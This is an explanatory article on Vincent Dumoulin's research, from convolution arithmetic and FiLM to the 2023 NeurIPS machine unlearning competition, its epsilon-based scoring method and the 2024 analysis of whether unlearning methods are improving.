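# Vincent Dumoulin on measuring progress in machine unlearning

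## Vincent Dumoulin's research before unlearning, to 2022

Vincent Dumoulin is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. Dumoulin took a doctorate at the Université de Montréal under Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, and Mila, a Montreal institute, lists Dumoulin as an alumnus on its *Vincent Dumoulin* page. Dumoulin interned with the Google Brain research team in 2016. Papers from 2017 still give the Montreal affiliation, and the publications on Google Research's *Vincent Dumoulin* page begin in 2018, so Dumoulin probably moved to Google around then. In 2023 Dumoulin was one of fourteen organizers of the first competition on machine unlearning, which *NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Competition* (Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2023) presented as a response to people's right to be forgotten. Dumoulin has also published on learning from human preferences.

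Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen examples had never been in its training data. Someone may ask a company to delete their photographs, or part of the data may turn out to be wrong, harmful or out of date. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), which Dumoulin co-wrote, sets out the basic terms. The forget set contains the training examples whose influence must be removed, and the retain set contains the rest. Training again from scratch on the retain set alone produces the retrained model, which is the standard for judging every other method because the forget set played no part in making it.

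Retraining also takes too much compute to repeat for every deletion request. Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining, but the only known way to do it for deep networks is to retrain all or part of the system. Approximate unlearning adjusts the trained model instead, which takes much less compute but generally comes without a guarantee. Checking how closely it matches retraining requires many unlearned and many retrained models, because random choices during training produce slightly different weights on every run.

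Before working on machine unlearning, Dumoulin spent about ten years on other research, mostly on how image networks compute and, from 2019, increasingly on how to test them.

### Convolution arithmetic

A convolutional network processes an image by sliding a small grid of weights, the kernel, across it. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, a feature map, which the next layer processes in the same way. The feature map's width depends on the input width (i), the kernel width (k), the distance the kernel moves between positions (the stride, s) and the number of zeros added at each edge (the padding, p). Dumoulin and Visin (2016) worked out this relation for newcomers to these networks in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*.

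The derivation is a matter of counting. A kernel that moves one pixel at a time over an unpadded input has i − k + 1 places to stop. Padding widens the input to i + 2p. A longer stride divides the number of moves by s, and since the kernel cannot make part of a move, the result rounds down:

output width = floor((i + 2p − k) / s) + 1

With a kernel of width 3, a stride of 2 and a padding of 1, an input 5 pixels wide allows (5 + 2 − 3) / 2 = 2 moves, which gives 3 outputs. An input 6 pixels wide allows 2.5 moves, which rounds down to 2, so it also gives 3 outputs, and the kernel never reaches the last column of the padded image. This does no harm as long as the network only shrinks images.

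Networks that produce images must instead turn a small grid into a large one, and many of them used an operation called the transposed convolution to do this. Dumoulin and Visin explained it with matrices. If a 4 × 4 image is unrolled into a list of 16 numbers, convolving it with a 3 × 3 kernel is the same as multiplying the list by a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns, where each row holds the kernel's nine weights and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by the transpose of that matrix turns 4 numbers into 16. The result has the shape of the original image but not its values, so they objected to the popular name "deconvolution", which in mathematics means an operation that undoes a convolution.

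Even the shape is ambiguous. A grid of width 3 could go back to a width of 5 or of 6. Dumoulin and Visin settled this with one more number, a, the remainder left over when s divides i + 2p − k. For a small grid of width o, the restored width is then

s(o − 1) + a + k − 2p

which comes to 5 when a is 0 and 6 when a is 1. A stride of s leaves s candidates, and the programmer has to pick one.

The guide's arithmetic still holds. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes the convolutional layer as the basic building block of convolutional networks, and its formula for the layer's output size matches the guide's for a stride of 1 and no padding.

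### Image generation

Transposed convolutions had a visible flaw. Up close, images from many of the networks of the time showed a faint checkerboard, worst in areas of strong color. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced it to uneven overlap. (For brevity they used the very name that Dumoulin's guide advises against.)

A transposed convolution uses each value in the small grid to add to a patch of the large one. Each patch is as wide as the kernel and starts one stride after the last. With a kernel of 3 and a stride of 2, the first patch covers pixels 1 to 3, the second covers 3 to 5 and the third covers 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 therefore get two contributions, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 get only one. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels get four times as many contributions as others, and a checkerboard pattern appears.

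Training could in principle find weights that even this out, but in practice networks struggle to learn them. The pattern already appears in the output of an untrained network with random weights, which suggests that the architecture causes it. Choosing a kernel width that the stride divides, such as 4 with a stride of 2, makes the coverage even and helps somewhat, but a network can still easily learn weights that bring the pattern back. The paper's example of this milder case is one of Dumoulin's own models.

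Their remedy was to enlarge the grid first, by copying each pixel into its new neighbors, and then run an ordinary convolution over the result, so that no pixel gets extra coverage because of its position. In their image generator, the pattern disappeared when every layer worked this way, and a single transposed convolution in the last layer was enough to bring it back. Dumoulin ran the matching experiments on artistic style transfer and got the same result. The evidence is pictures rather than measurements, which seems reasonable for a visual flaw. They had difficulty with bilinear interpolation, a smoother kind of resizing, and could not tell whether the method or their settings were to blame.

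The model with the milder checkerboards came from *Adversarially Learned Inference* (Dumoulin, Belghazi and colleagues, 2016), which addressed a different problem. They started from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image. A discriminator learns to tell such images from real ones, while the generator learns to make them harder to distinguish. The images come out sharp, but a GAN offers no way to get from an existing photograph to its code. A rival design, the variational autoencoder, includes an encoder that goes from image to code, but its images tend to be blurry.

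Dumoulin and colleagues put an encoder inside the adversarial game. Their discriminator judges pairs of image and code. In one kind of pair, the image x is real and the code comes from the encoder; in the other, the code z is random and the image comes from the generator. The discriminator D tries to maximize the following quantity while the encoder and generator try to minimize it:

average of log D(x, encoder(x)) + average of log(1 − D(generator(z), z))

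Against a perfect discriminator, the encoder and generator do best by making both kinds of pair follow the same distribution. This requires realistic images, and it also requires the encoder to assign each photograph a code from which the generator could plausibly have produced it. Jeff Donahue and colleagues independently developed the same model and named it the Bidirectional GAN.

The results were decent but not decisive. On photographs of house numbers, with labels for only some of the training images, the model misclassified 7.42% of the test digits, compared with 8.11% for an earlier GAN, a difference within the error margins. On an artificial problem with 25 clusters of points, it covered an average of 13.4 clusters over ten runs, compared with 10.4 for a plain GAN, but the counts varied very widely between runs.

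When the model encoded a photograph and decoded it again, the copy was crisp but often wrong. Objects moved or changed color, and in extreme cases turned into different objects. The training objective doesn't directly reward a faithful copy, and Dumoulin and his coauthors took the errors as a sign that the model had not fitted the data well enough. *Generalized Adversarially Learned Inference* (2020) later extended the adversarial game from pairs of variables to groups of any size, with a discriminator that sorts the groups into any number of classes.

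### One scale and one shift

Style transfer means redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting. By 2016 a network could do this in a single pass, but only for one painting, so a phone app with thirty styles needed thirty networks. Dumoulin, Shlens and Kudlur (2016) thought this was wasteful because many impressionist paintings, for example, share brush strokes but differ in palette. Their paper, *A Learned Representation For Artistic Style*, fitted 32 styles into one network.

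The method rests on a step called instance normalization. For each feature map, the network subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the map's overall level and contrast. It then multiplies by a learned number, gamma, and adds another, beta. Dumoulin and colleagues gave every style s its own gammas and betas and shared all the other weights:

output = gamma(s) × (x − mean) / standard deviation + beta(s)

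They called this conditional instance normalization and were surprised that it was enough. In a typical network, only about 3,000 of the roughly 1.6 million parameters (0.2%) are specific to individual styles.

Dumoulin and his co-authors compared one network trained on ten Monet paintings with ten networks trained on one painting each. The shared network was only about 9% worse at preserving the content of the photograph, as measured by the training loss, and any difference in style was within the noise. To add another painting, Monet's *Plum Trees in Blossom*, they froze the shared weights and trained only a new set of gammas and betas. After 5,000 steps, the images were comparable to those from a new network trained for 40,000. Averaging the gammas and betas of two paintings blended their styles smoothly.

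It was less clear why so few numbers had such a large effect. Dumoulin and his co-authors suggested that the shared weights encode "elements of style" which each painting turns up or down, but they did not test this. They also noticed that smaller networks gave similar images, so another possibility is that the task never needed most of the network.

Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, pointed out that the method's parameters grew with the number of styles and that it could not adapt to a new style without retraining the network. The second criticism is a little harsh, since the retraining in the *Plum Trees* experiment changed only a small fraction of the parameters, but every new painting did need some training. Ghiasi, Lee and colleagues (2017), including Dumoulin, removed that need in *Exploring the structure of a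 real-time, arbitrary neural artistic stylization network*. They trained a second network on roughly 80,000 paintings to predict the gammas and betas from a picture of the painting, and it worked on paintings outside the training set.

If a network can compute gamma and beta from a picture, it can compute them from anything. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, again with Dumoulin, computed them from a question. FiLM stands for feature-wise linear modulation, and the operation is the same one with the normalization made optional:

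FiLM(feature) = gamma × feature + beta

One network processes the words of a question and outputs a gamma and a beta for each feature map at four points in a second network, which processes the image. A gamma of zero shuts a feature map off, a negative gamma inverts it, and a large gamma amplifies it. The question affects the image network only through these values. The same gamma and beta apply at every location in the image, so the computation required for the operation does not grow with resolution.

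The test, CLEVR, pairs computer-drawn scenes of simple solids with questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether there are fewer tiny yellow cylinders than yellow metal cubes. FiLM answered 97.7% correctly. The best earlier method without extra supervision or hints had reached 95.5%, so the error rate fell by about half, from 4.5% to 2.3%. A method that also learned from step-by-step solutions to the questions had reached 96.9%, and it still did better than FiLM at comparing numbers of objects.

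People scored 92.6%, but the comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because they did worst on counting and comparing numbers, and every answer in CLEVR is one of 28 words. It seems more telling that FiLM needed no parts built specially for reasoning, while several of its competitors had them. Perez and colleagues also found that the network based its answers on the right regions of the image, even though FiLM cannot single out a location directly. Their explanation is that amplifying a feature such as "yellow" produces large values wherever something yellow is.

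Dumoulin, Perez and five co-authors then organized this family of methods in *Feature-wise transformations* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill. They treated conditional instance normalization as FiLM with a lookup table. The model in the style paper looks up gamma and beta by the painting's number, while the later models compute them. They wrote that FiLM's layers were "heavily inspired" by the style work.

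Some familiar techniques are also special cases of FiLM. One is the common practice of appending extra information z to a network's input x. A layer that multiplies both by one weight matrix computes W1·x + W2·z, and the second term is just a shift that depends on z, so appending is FiLM with gamma fixed at 1. Gating, which multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1, is FiLM with a restricted gamma and no beta. The article is a survey, so its evidence is the number of systems that fit the pattern, from speech generation to Atari games, rather than a new experiment. *CLOSURE* (2019), a study of how well CLEVR models generalize, included FiLM in its comparison as the most generic method.

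### Testing with few examples

Few-shot classification is the task of recognizing new kinds of object from a handful of labeled examples of each. In 2019 Eleni Triantafillou, who later led the unlearning competition, published Meta-Dataset with Dumoulin and others, a benchmark for this task that appeared at a conference the following year, according to the computer science bibliography DBLP's *Vincent Dumoulin* page. Its test problems come from different image datasets and vary in the number of classes and the number of examples per class. This variation exposes methods that only work in one fixed format, such as five classes with one example each.

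Dumoulin soon returned to the subject of strides, using the benchmark in work with colleagues. A layer with a stride of 2 skips positions, and image detail too fine for the resulting coarser grid appears as false patterns, an effect called aliasing. Cristina Vasconcelos, Dumoulin and colleagues (2021) inserted fixed blur filters at key points in standard image networks to remove the fine detail before the layer skipped over it. In the abstract at Mila, they reported better results on corrupted photographs and on Meta-Dataset, with no additional trainable parameters. They also found that varying the training images could not fix the problem by itself, since the problem, like the checkerboards, came from the architecture.

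Meta-Dataset made it possible to compare two approaches to few-shot learning, and Dumoulin then led that comparison. Meta-learning trains a system on many small practice problems so that it becomes good at learning new ones. Transfer learning trains one network on a large dataset and then adapts it to the new task. The researchers working on each approach had nearly the same goals, but the two communities mostly measured progress separately and by their own rules, so nobody could say which approach was ahead. Dumoulin, Neil Houlsby and colleagues (2021) combined Meta-Dataset with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a test from the transfer learning community, and named the result VTAB+MD.

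Transfer learning did better than meta-learning overall. According to the abstract at Mila, a family of large transfer models called Big Transfer beat the competing approaches on average on Meta-Dataset, the meta-learners' own benchmark. It did so even when trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Meta-learners trained on Meta-Dataset, meanwhile, struggled on VTAB. But larger transfer models did no better on the Meta-Dataset tasks least like the training data, so the result doesn't show that scale solves few-shot learning.

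Dumoulin and his coauthors also found several differences in how the two communities ran their tests, and examined whether some of them contributed to the gap. Two years later, he and the other organizers of the unlearning competition described a similar problem in unlearning. In Google Research's *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*, they called inconsistent metrics and the lack of a standard protocol a serious obstacle, because no one could directly compare the published methods.

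## The 2023 unlearning competition and how it scored forgetting

Before 2023, some papers on unlearning reported the model's accuracy on the forget set, while others reported its distance from a retrained model. Still others reported the failure rate of a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's behavior whether an example was in its training data. Google Research listed these measures when it announced the competition in June 2023. Nobody can convert one measure into another, and each is hard to interpret by itself. A retrained model also classifies many of the forgotten examples correctly, so low accuracy on them isn't necessarily good. Retraining gives a different model each time, so there is no single model to measure the distance from. And an attack may fail only because it is weak.

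The competition was meant to give the field a common measure. NeurIPS (2023), the machine learning conference that accepted it, listed 14 organizers, seven of whom, including Dumoulin, were affiliated with Google. The others worked at universities and institutes in Britain, France, Spain and China.

### The task

The organizers of the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition imagined a company that has trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs, after which some of those people ask it to delete their data. *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023), which the organizers wrote in August and released when submissions opened, describes the setup. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image classifier, to sort faces into ten age groups, using 30 passes over photographs from the CASIA-SURF face dataset. It reached 98.98% accuracy on the training images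 and 96.43% on unseen test images.

The forget set was about 2% of the training images. Each person's images all went into either the forget set or the retain set, as they would if that person had asked for deletion. The age groups were very uneven in size, and the forget set came from only two of them, with the vast majority from the largest. The competition therefore mostly tested whether a method could forget faces from the age group with the most training examples.

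Entrants wrote a function that takes the original model, the retain set and the forget set and returns an unlearned model. They never had access to the faces, but they could practice on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small images of animals and vehicles. The notebook in the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge's *Starting kit now available* (2023) scored these practice attempts with a simple membership inference attack. For the competition itself, entrants sent their code to Kaggle, a website for data science contests, which ran each entry 512 times.

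One entrant asked whether each of the 512 runs divided the data differently. Triantafillou (2023) replied in *Competition launched!* that every run used the same forget set, and that the runs were repeated to estimate the range of models an entry could produce. Every run also started from the same original model to save computation.

All 512 runs had to finish within eight hours, or about 56 seconds each. The scoring document put this limit at about 20% of the time needed for retraining, although *Machine Unlearning*, a later slide presentation by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, put it at 10%. The competition set a limit because an imperfect method is worth using only if it is much faster than retraining. The limit was pass or fail, so an entry that took five seconds per model had no advantage over one that took fifty.

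The organizers had planned to open the competition in mid-July, but submissions opened on September 11, 2023. They closed at the end of November: the competition's website gives the 27th and the 2024 findings paper the 30th. According to that paper, by Triantafillou and colleagues, 1,338 people from 72 countries took part, and at the close there were 1,121 teams and 1,923 submissions. (The abstract's "nearly 1,200" teams is a loose figure.)

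### From a definition to a score

The score starts from a formal definition of unlearning. Since retraining and unlearning each produce a range of possible models, some more probable than others, the definition compares the two ranges. For a given dataset and forget set, a method achieves (epsilon, delta)-unlearning if both of these hold for every possible set of models R:

Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^epsilon × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + delta

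Pr[unlearned model is in R] ≤ e^epsilon × Pr[retrained model is in R] + delta

If epsilon and delta are both 0, any given model is equally likely under the two procedures, which is exact unlearning. With delta still at 0, an epsilon of 0.5 means no outcome is more than 1.65 times as likely under one procedure as under the other, and an epsilon of 2 raises that limit to about 7.4. Delta is a small allowance for exceptions to the limit set by epsilon.

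The inequalities come from differential privacy, a standard that a training procedure meets if adding or removing any one training example hardly changes the distribution of models it produces. The guarantee has to hold for every possible dataset, and a stronger version covers any group of examples up to a certain size. The competition's definition is much weaker because it only has to hold for one fixed dataset and one fixed forget set.

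The organizers pointed out that if training already satisfies differential privacy for groups as large as the forget set, doing nothing counts as unlearning, because the original model is already close to one retrained without that data. But such training tends to reduce accuracy, and the organizers hoped that unlearning could offer a better compromise.

Nobody can check the inequalities directly for every set of models, so the organizers used a method developed for auditing differential privacy, in which an attack classifies a model as unlearned or retrained. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that the attack labels "retrained", and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that it labels "unlearned".

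Now let R be the set of models that the attack labels "retrained". A retrained model is in R with probability 1 − FNR, and an unlearned one with probability FPR. The first inequality then becomes

1 − FNR ≤ e^epsilon × FPR + delta

Solving this for epsilon gives a minimum value. The models outside R give another, and the estimate is the larger of the two:

epsilon = max( log((1 − delta − FPR) / FNR), log((1 − delta − FNR) / FPR) )

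An attack that makes few errors gives a large epsilon, which means poor unlearning. Epsilon can be small despite poor unlearning if the attack is weak, so the score depends heavily on the quality of the attacks.

The organizers compared the models' outputs rather than their weights, because a ResNet-18 has millions of weights and estimating how two procedures differ across so many dimensions is impractical. They showed each model a face from the forget set and took the probability p that it gave to the correct age group. They then converted p to log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out the values near 0 and 1 and makes the distribution closer to a bell curve. Triantafillou and colleagues cite earlier work in which access to the weights did not always improve an attack. Still, comparing outputs can only underestimate the difference between the models, because a trace in the weights doesn't affect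 the score unless it changes the outputs for these faces.

For each face, this gave 512 numbers from unlearned models and 512 from retrained ones. The organizers analyzed each face separately because some are harder to classify than others. The numbers for different faces therefore fall in different ranges, and pooling them would make the comparison unreliable.

The organizers used two families of attack on these numbers. A single-threshold attack picks a cutoff and assigns everything above it to the group with the higher median. This works when one group is shifted relative to the other, but it separates them poorly when both have the same center and one is much more tightly bunched. A double-threshold attack handles that case by picking two cutoffs and assigning everything between them to the more tightly bunched group. The scoring code tried many cutoffs of both kinds and kept the largest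 epsilon for each face. The organizers avoided more elaborate attacks because they worried these would fit chance patterns in the sample.

Suppose the strongest attack on one face has a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.3, and delta is 0. The two candidates for the face's epsilon are log(0.8 / 0.3) = 0.98 and log(0.7 / 0.2) = 1.25, and epsilon is the larger, 1.25.

The next step converts epsilon into points. An epsilon below 0.5 earns 1 point, and each further increase of 0.5 halves the points. The formula in the 2024 paper, read literally, starts at 2 points, but the paper numbers its bins from 1, so the points match those in the 2023 document. The 13 bins end at 6.5. With 512 models on each side, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so no finite estimate can exceed about 6.2.

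If the forget set has four faces, including the one above, the points might be as follows.

| Epsilon of the face | Bin | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2.1 | 2 to 2.5 | 0.0625 |

The average, 0.453, is the forgetting quality, F. The last step adjusts it for utility, meaning how accurate the model remains on the retain set and on unseen test data:

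final score = F × (unlearned retain accuracy / retrained retain accuracy) × (unlearned test accuracy / retrained test accuracy)

If the two ratios are 0.98 and 0.95, the final score is 0.453 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.42.

Actual scores were much lower, with the fifth-place team reporting results between 0.07 and 0.08. If every face had earned that team about the same number of points, each face's epsilon would have been around 2.

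### The organizers' choices

The organizers considered scoring methods by the largest epsilon in the forget set, which is closer to the usual idea of a privacy guarantee than an average is. They chose the average because many methods do about equally badly on their worst example, so a ranking based on it would have shown little about how they differ on the rest. That is a good reason in a contest, but averaging fits poorly with the scenario of people asking for deletion. In a forget set of 100 faces, one method might forget 98 almost perfectly and leave two completely exposed, which gives an F of about 0.98. Another might leave every face with an epsilon of 0.6 and get 0.5. The first method scores nearly twice as high, but the two people it left exposed would probably prefer the second.

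The halving of points makes this stronger. Reducing a face's epsilon from 0.7 to 0.3 adds half a point. Reducing it from 3.2 to 2.2 adds less than a twentieth of a point, even though the improvement is much larger and the person is much more exposed. Entrants therefore had good reason to concentrate on faces their method had already nearly forgotten.

If an attack made no errors of either kind, the organizers set epsilon to infinity. If exactly one of the two error rates was zero, the formula would also give infinity, but they discarded the attack because they assumed the zero came from having too few models. That was sensible in many cases. For example, if three of the 512 unlearned models lie above some high cutoff and no retrained model does, the difference could easily be due to chance.

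But if one retrained model also lies above the cutoff, neither rate is zero, so the attack is kept, and with delta at 0 it gives an epsilon of log 3, or about 1.1. The face's score then drops from 1 point to 0.25 because of four models out of 1,024, which could happen even if the unlearning were perfect. A delta above 0 reduces the effect, and the effect matters only if the code tries cutoffs that far out. Still, even real retraining would probably have scored below 1.

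The rule could also fail in the opposite direction, by discarding an attack that identifies 90% of the unlearned models and never mislabels a retrained one. Such an attack is very strong evidence of poor unlearning. Discarding it does little harm if the code also tries a slightly different cutoff that produces one error, because the attack then gives an epsilon of about 6.

A more principled solution, described in the scoring document, is to replace each measured error rate with the highest rate that is still plausible given the number of models. The organizers mostly used the raw rates to save computation, but wrote that they might apply the stricter method to the top entries. In one comparison in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026), even an attack with no errors could not establish an epsilon above zero with ten evaluation runs. With 512 models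 on each side, the same kind of interval would support an epsilon of about 4.9 for an errorless attack chosen in advance. The competition's sample was therefore large enough to detect complete failures, but less suited to finer distinctions.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also built a stronger test, and its results raise a larger problem for scoring one face at a time. They took 4,500 images from the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 and, in each run, trained a model on a random half of them plus the rest of the data. After the model had unlearned that half, their test guessed which of the 4,500 images it had been trained on. They used the number of correct guesses to calculate a lower bound on epsilon with 95% confidence.

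For fine-tuning on the retain set, which continues training without the forgotten examples and was also the competition's baseline, the bound was 81.5. No score in the competition could have shown a value near this, since its finite estimates stop at about 6.2. Part of the gap comes from the different data and from an attacker who knows the model's starting weights and the order of the training data, but the main reason is probably that weak clues about thousands of images add up. The formal definition concerns the whole model, so a small epsilon for each face does not guarantee a small epsilon for the whole forget set.

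The organizers also kept parts of the evaluation secret. Entrants knew the general method but not the attacks or how the organizers converted a model's output into a number, because the organizers wanted unlearning methods that would work under other tests too. Their slides list two "nightmare scenarios": that nobody would beat the baseline, or that someone would find a "backdoor" in the evaluation and win without really unlearning. The first did not happen, since 40% of leaderboard entries scored above the baseline.

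Secrecy only partly prevented entrants from tuning their methods to the metric. A public leaderboard showed them their scores for eleven weeks, so they could adjust a method until its score went up without knowing why, and the slides on the fourth-place entry mention tuning on those scores. For the final ranking, the organizers ran the entries on a new random division of the data, which guards against methods that suit one particular forget set, but they used the same attacks. Triantafillou and colleagues later acknowledged that the entrants had developed their methods by improving this specific metric.

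Kaggle needed a single ranking, so the organizers had to combine forgetting and utility in one number. They called this "unavoidably lossy" and said that they might report the parts separately afterward. Multiplying the two also seems to give forgetting rather a lot of weight. Moving every face into the next better bin doubles F, so an entry could lose half its test accuracy and keep the same score. The formula also differs slightly from the stated aim. According to the scoring document, utility is good when the unlearned model's accuracy is close to the retrained model's, but a model that is more accurate than the retrained one gets a bonus because its ratio is above 1.

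The organizers wrote that how to measure unlearning was as much a research problem as unlearning itself, and that they could not guarantee that their score was flawless or that the results would apply elsewhere. The contest covered one dataset, one network, one kind of forget set and one value of delta. It also excluded methods that change the original training to make later deletion easier. The organizers used fewer models than they wanted, to keep the scoring time practical, and considered running the top five entries again with many more.

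The organizers published the scoring code in May 2024, according to the Machine Unlearning Competition website, so other researchers could use the same measure. Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, applied the official metric to three of the top methods, but used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because the competition's face dataset, CASIA-SURF, was no longer free. Their scores therefore can't be compared directly with the 2023 leaderboard. Tu, Hu and Ma (2025), in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, still called reliable evaluation an open research question and proposed a different framework.

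## What the 2024 paper found about progress

After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues, including Dumoulin, reran the top eight entries, except the fifth, which they could not reproduce. They used far more models this time and compared the entries with methods from the research literature. The entries are named after their teams or authors: Fanchuan (first), Kookmin (second), Seif (third), Sebastian (fourth), Amnesiacs, Sun and Forget.

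The comparison also included the contest's baseline, finetuning on the retain set, and five published methods. NegGrad+ trains the model to do better on the retain set and worse on the forget set at the same time. SCRUB is similar but uses a copy of the original model as a reference, training the unlearned model to match the copy's outputs on the retain set and differ from them on the forget set. Random Label trains on the forget set with random labels and then on the retain set with the correct ones. SalUn does much the same but changes only the weights that respond most strongly to the forget set. L1 Sparse is finetuning with a penalty that pushes weights toward zero.

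### Erasing and repairing

Most of the entries first damage the model to remove the influence of the forget set, then train it on the retain set to restore its accuracy. Triantafillou and colleagues called these phases "erase" and "repair". The names are approximate, because training only on the retain set also gradually erases what the network learned from other images.

Fanchuan erases by working on the model's outputs. It first makes one pass over the forget set, pushing the model toward giving all ten age groups the same probability for each forgotten face. In each of eight more rounds, it makes the outputs for forgotten faces less like those for retained faces, then does a pass of ordinary training on the retain set.

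To erase information, Kookmin's method calculates how much NegGrad+ would change each weight in the convolutional layers and resets the 30% it would change least. It then trains the model on the retain set. During that training, the convolutional weights that were not reset have a tenth of the learning rate of the other weights.

Sebastian, the most drastic method, resets the smallest 99% of the weights in the convolutional and fully connected layers. It then trains on the retain set, with an extra loss term that keeps the model about as certain of each prediction as the original model was. Because so few of the old weights remain, this seems closer to retraining with a head start than to adjusting a trained model.

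### Results on the face data

Several of the seven entries beat the published methods on forgetting quality (F) and on the final score, which adjusts F for utility. Sebastian had the best F but lost the most in the adjustment, which is unsurprising because it throws away nearly all the weights. SCRUB had high accuracy but a low F. Kookmin and Seif kept high accuracy on the retain set but did worse on test images, while Forget was less accurate on the retain set than on test images.

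Dumoulin and his coauthors also compared F with the accuracy gap, which they considered the most common measure in the literature. The finetuned model still classified 93.6% of the forget set correctly, compared with 85.6% for retrained models, a gap of 8 percentage points. (The paper calls this the "lowest" gap, evidently a slip, since the same sentence treats it as a poor result.) Finetuning also had the lowest F, so it was the worst method by both measures. The two measures matched much less closely for the other methods, several of which had similar gaps but very different values of F.

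This can happen because the gap compares only two averages. Suppose retrained models misclassify the same 14 unusual faces out of 100, and an unlearned model misclassifies 14 other faces. The accuracy gap is zero, yet an attack that uses any of those 28 faces can distinguish the models. Unlike F, the gap also doesn't reflect how confident the model is.

Triantafillou and colleagues ran a simple membership inference attack, in which they trained a classifier to tell forgotten faces from test faces by the model's loss, and compared its accuracy on unlearned and retrained models. Even with 500 models of each kind, the error margins were too wide for firm conclusions. The results suggested that the contest entries beat finetuning on this measure too, but that their ranking differed from the one based on F.

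Some faces were hard for all twelve methods to unlearn. A finite epsilon could not go much above 6, so a face's epsilons over the twelve methods could total at most about 72, and some faces came close to that. Switching to another of these methods would hardly help the people in those photographs.

Other faces were hard for only some methods. The hardest faces for Sebastian and Forget, the methods with the two best values of F, overlapped little. Forget also left very few faces with an epsilon above 4, unlike the other top entries, so it may suit people who care most about the worst cases.

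These differences suggest that combining methods might work better than using any one of them, and Dumoulin and his coauthors tried a simple version of this. They replaced the repair phases of Kookmin and Fanchuan with Seif's, which takes larger training steps on batches with many faces from the largest age group. This helped Kookmin a little but hurt Fanchuan, perhaps because Fanchuan alternates between erasing and repairing, which makes it more sensitive to uneven steps. They did not tune the combinations, so neither result is strong evidence of how well combined methods could perform.

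### The cost of measuring

One estimate of F took 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models, and the authors usually made 20 estimates to get error margins. In their most rigorous setup, every estimate used new models, and each unlearned model started from its own original model. This required 20,480 original and 20,480 retrained models. They compared this setup with three that needed less computation.

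| Setup | Original models to train | Retrained models to train |
|---|---|---|
| New models for every estimate | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Bootstrapping | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Same models for every estimate | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| One original model for everything | 1 | 1,024 |

Bootstrapping means training one pool of models, then randomly drawing 1,024 of each kind for every estimate, with repeats allowed. A pool of 8,192 gave results reasonably close to those of the full setup with 60% less training. In the third setup, only the unlearning runs again for each estimate.

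The first three setups gave similar values of F and the same ranking. The contest had used the setup that needs the least compute, with 512 models. That setup underrated Fanchuan, which still won. Fanchuan adds no random noise, so its runs from a single starting model probably end up too similar to match the variety of retrained models.

The authors also checked the attack for bias. It sets its cutoff using the same models on which it then counts its errors, so chance patterns can make the unlearning look worse than it is. To measure this effect, they chose the cutoff on one set of models and counted the errors on another. They smoothed the second set's distribution beforehand because a cutoff from the first set might produce no errors of one kind on the second, and the scoring code discards such cases. F was somewhat higher, as expected, but the ranking did not change.

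These checks make the ranking more believable, but producing it still takes a lot of compute. In a talk on the findings, *Are we making progress in machine unlearning?*, Triantafillou (2024) asked whether approximate unlearning really takes less compute than retraining if it needs frequent, compute-heavy evaluation.

Suppose a company estimates F once, using 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models, and each run of the unlearning method takes a fifth as long as retraining, which was roughly the contest's limit. The estimate then takes as much compute as about 2,250 retrainings. Each deletion request afterward saves four-fifths of a retraining, so it takes about 2,800 requests to save as much compute as the estimate used.

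Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledged that evaluation on this scale could defeat the purpose of approximate unlearning. They answered that one evaluation might serve for many deletion requests. That works only if the method performs about as well on new forget sets and new data as it did in the evaluation.

### A second dataset

Dumoulin and his co-authors also tested the methods on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. They matched the problem to the face data as closely as they could, to give the methods' settings the best chance of carrying over. They cut FEMNIST to the same size as the face dataset, 30,400 images, and kept each writer's characters together in either the forget set, which had 467 images, or the retain set. They first ran each method with its settings from the face data, then allowed light tuning, with three values for each of three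 settings.

Only some of the contest entries kept their lead over the published methods. Random Label did notably well with light tuning and beat some of the top entries. Sebastian remained one of the strongest methods and was by far the best with unchanged settings, which the authors thought might be due to its simplicity. They found no good settings for Fanchuan, the winner, among those they tried. Seif's repair phase had weights written for the ten age groups, so the authors had to replace that phase with ordinary training.

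The 2024 paper notes that a method that does badly here might do well with extensive tuning, which might change the ranking. That is fair, but tuning adds computation because every setting tried needs its own measurement. A measure that takes less compute, such as the accuracy gap, may pick the wrong setting.

### The claim of substantial progress

Triantafillou and colleagues concluded that the leading entries showed "substantial progress" over existing methods on their metric. The comparison may favor the entrants, who had tuned their methods to this score, while the researchers behind the published methods had never seen it. Triantafillou and colleagues did search 27 combinations of settings for each published method, or 15 for L1 Sparse.

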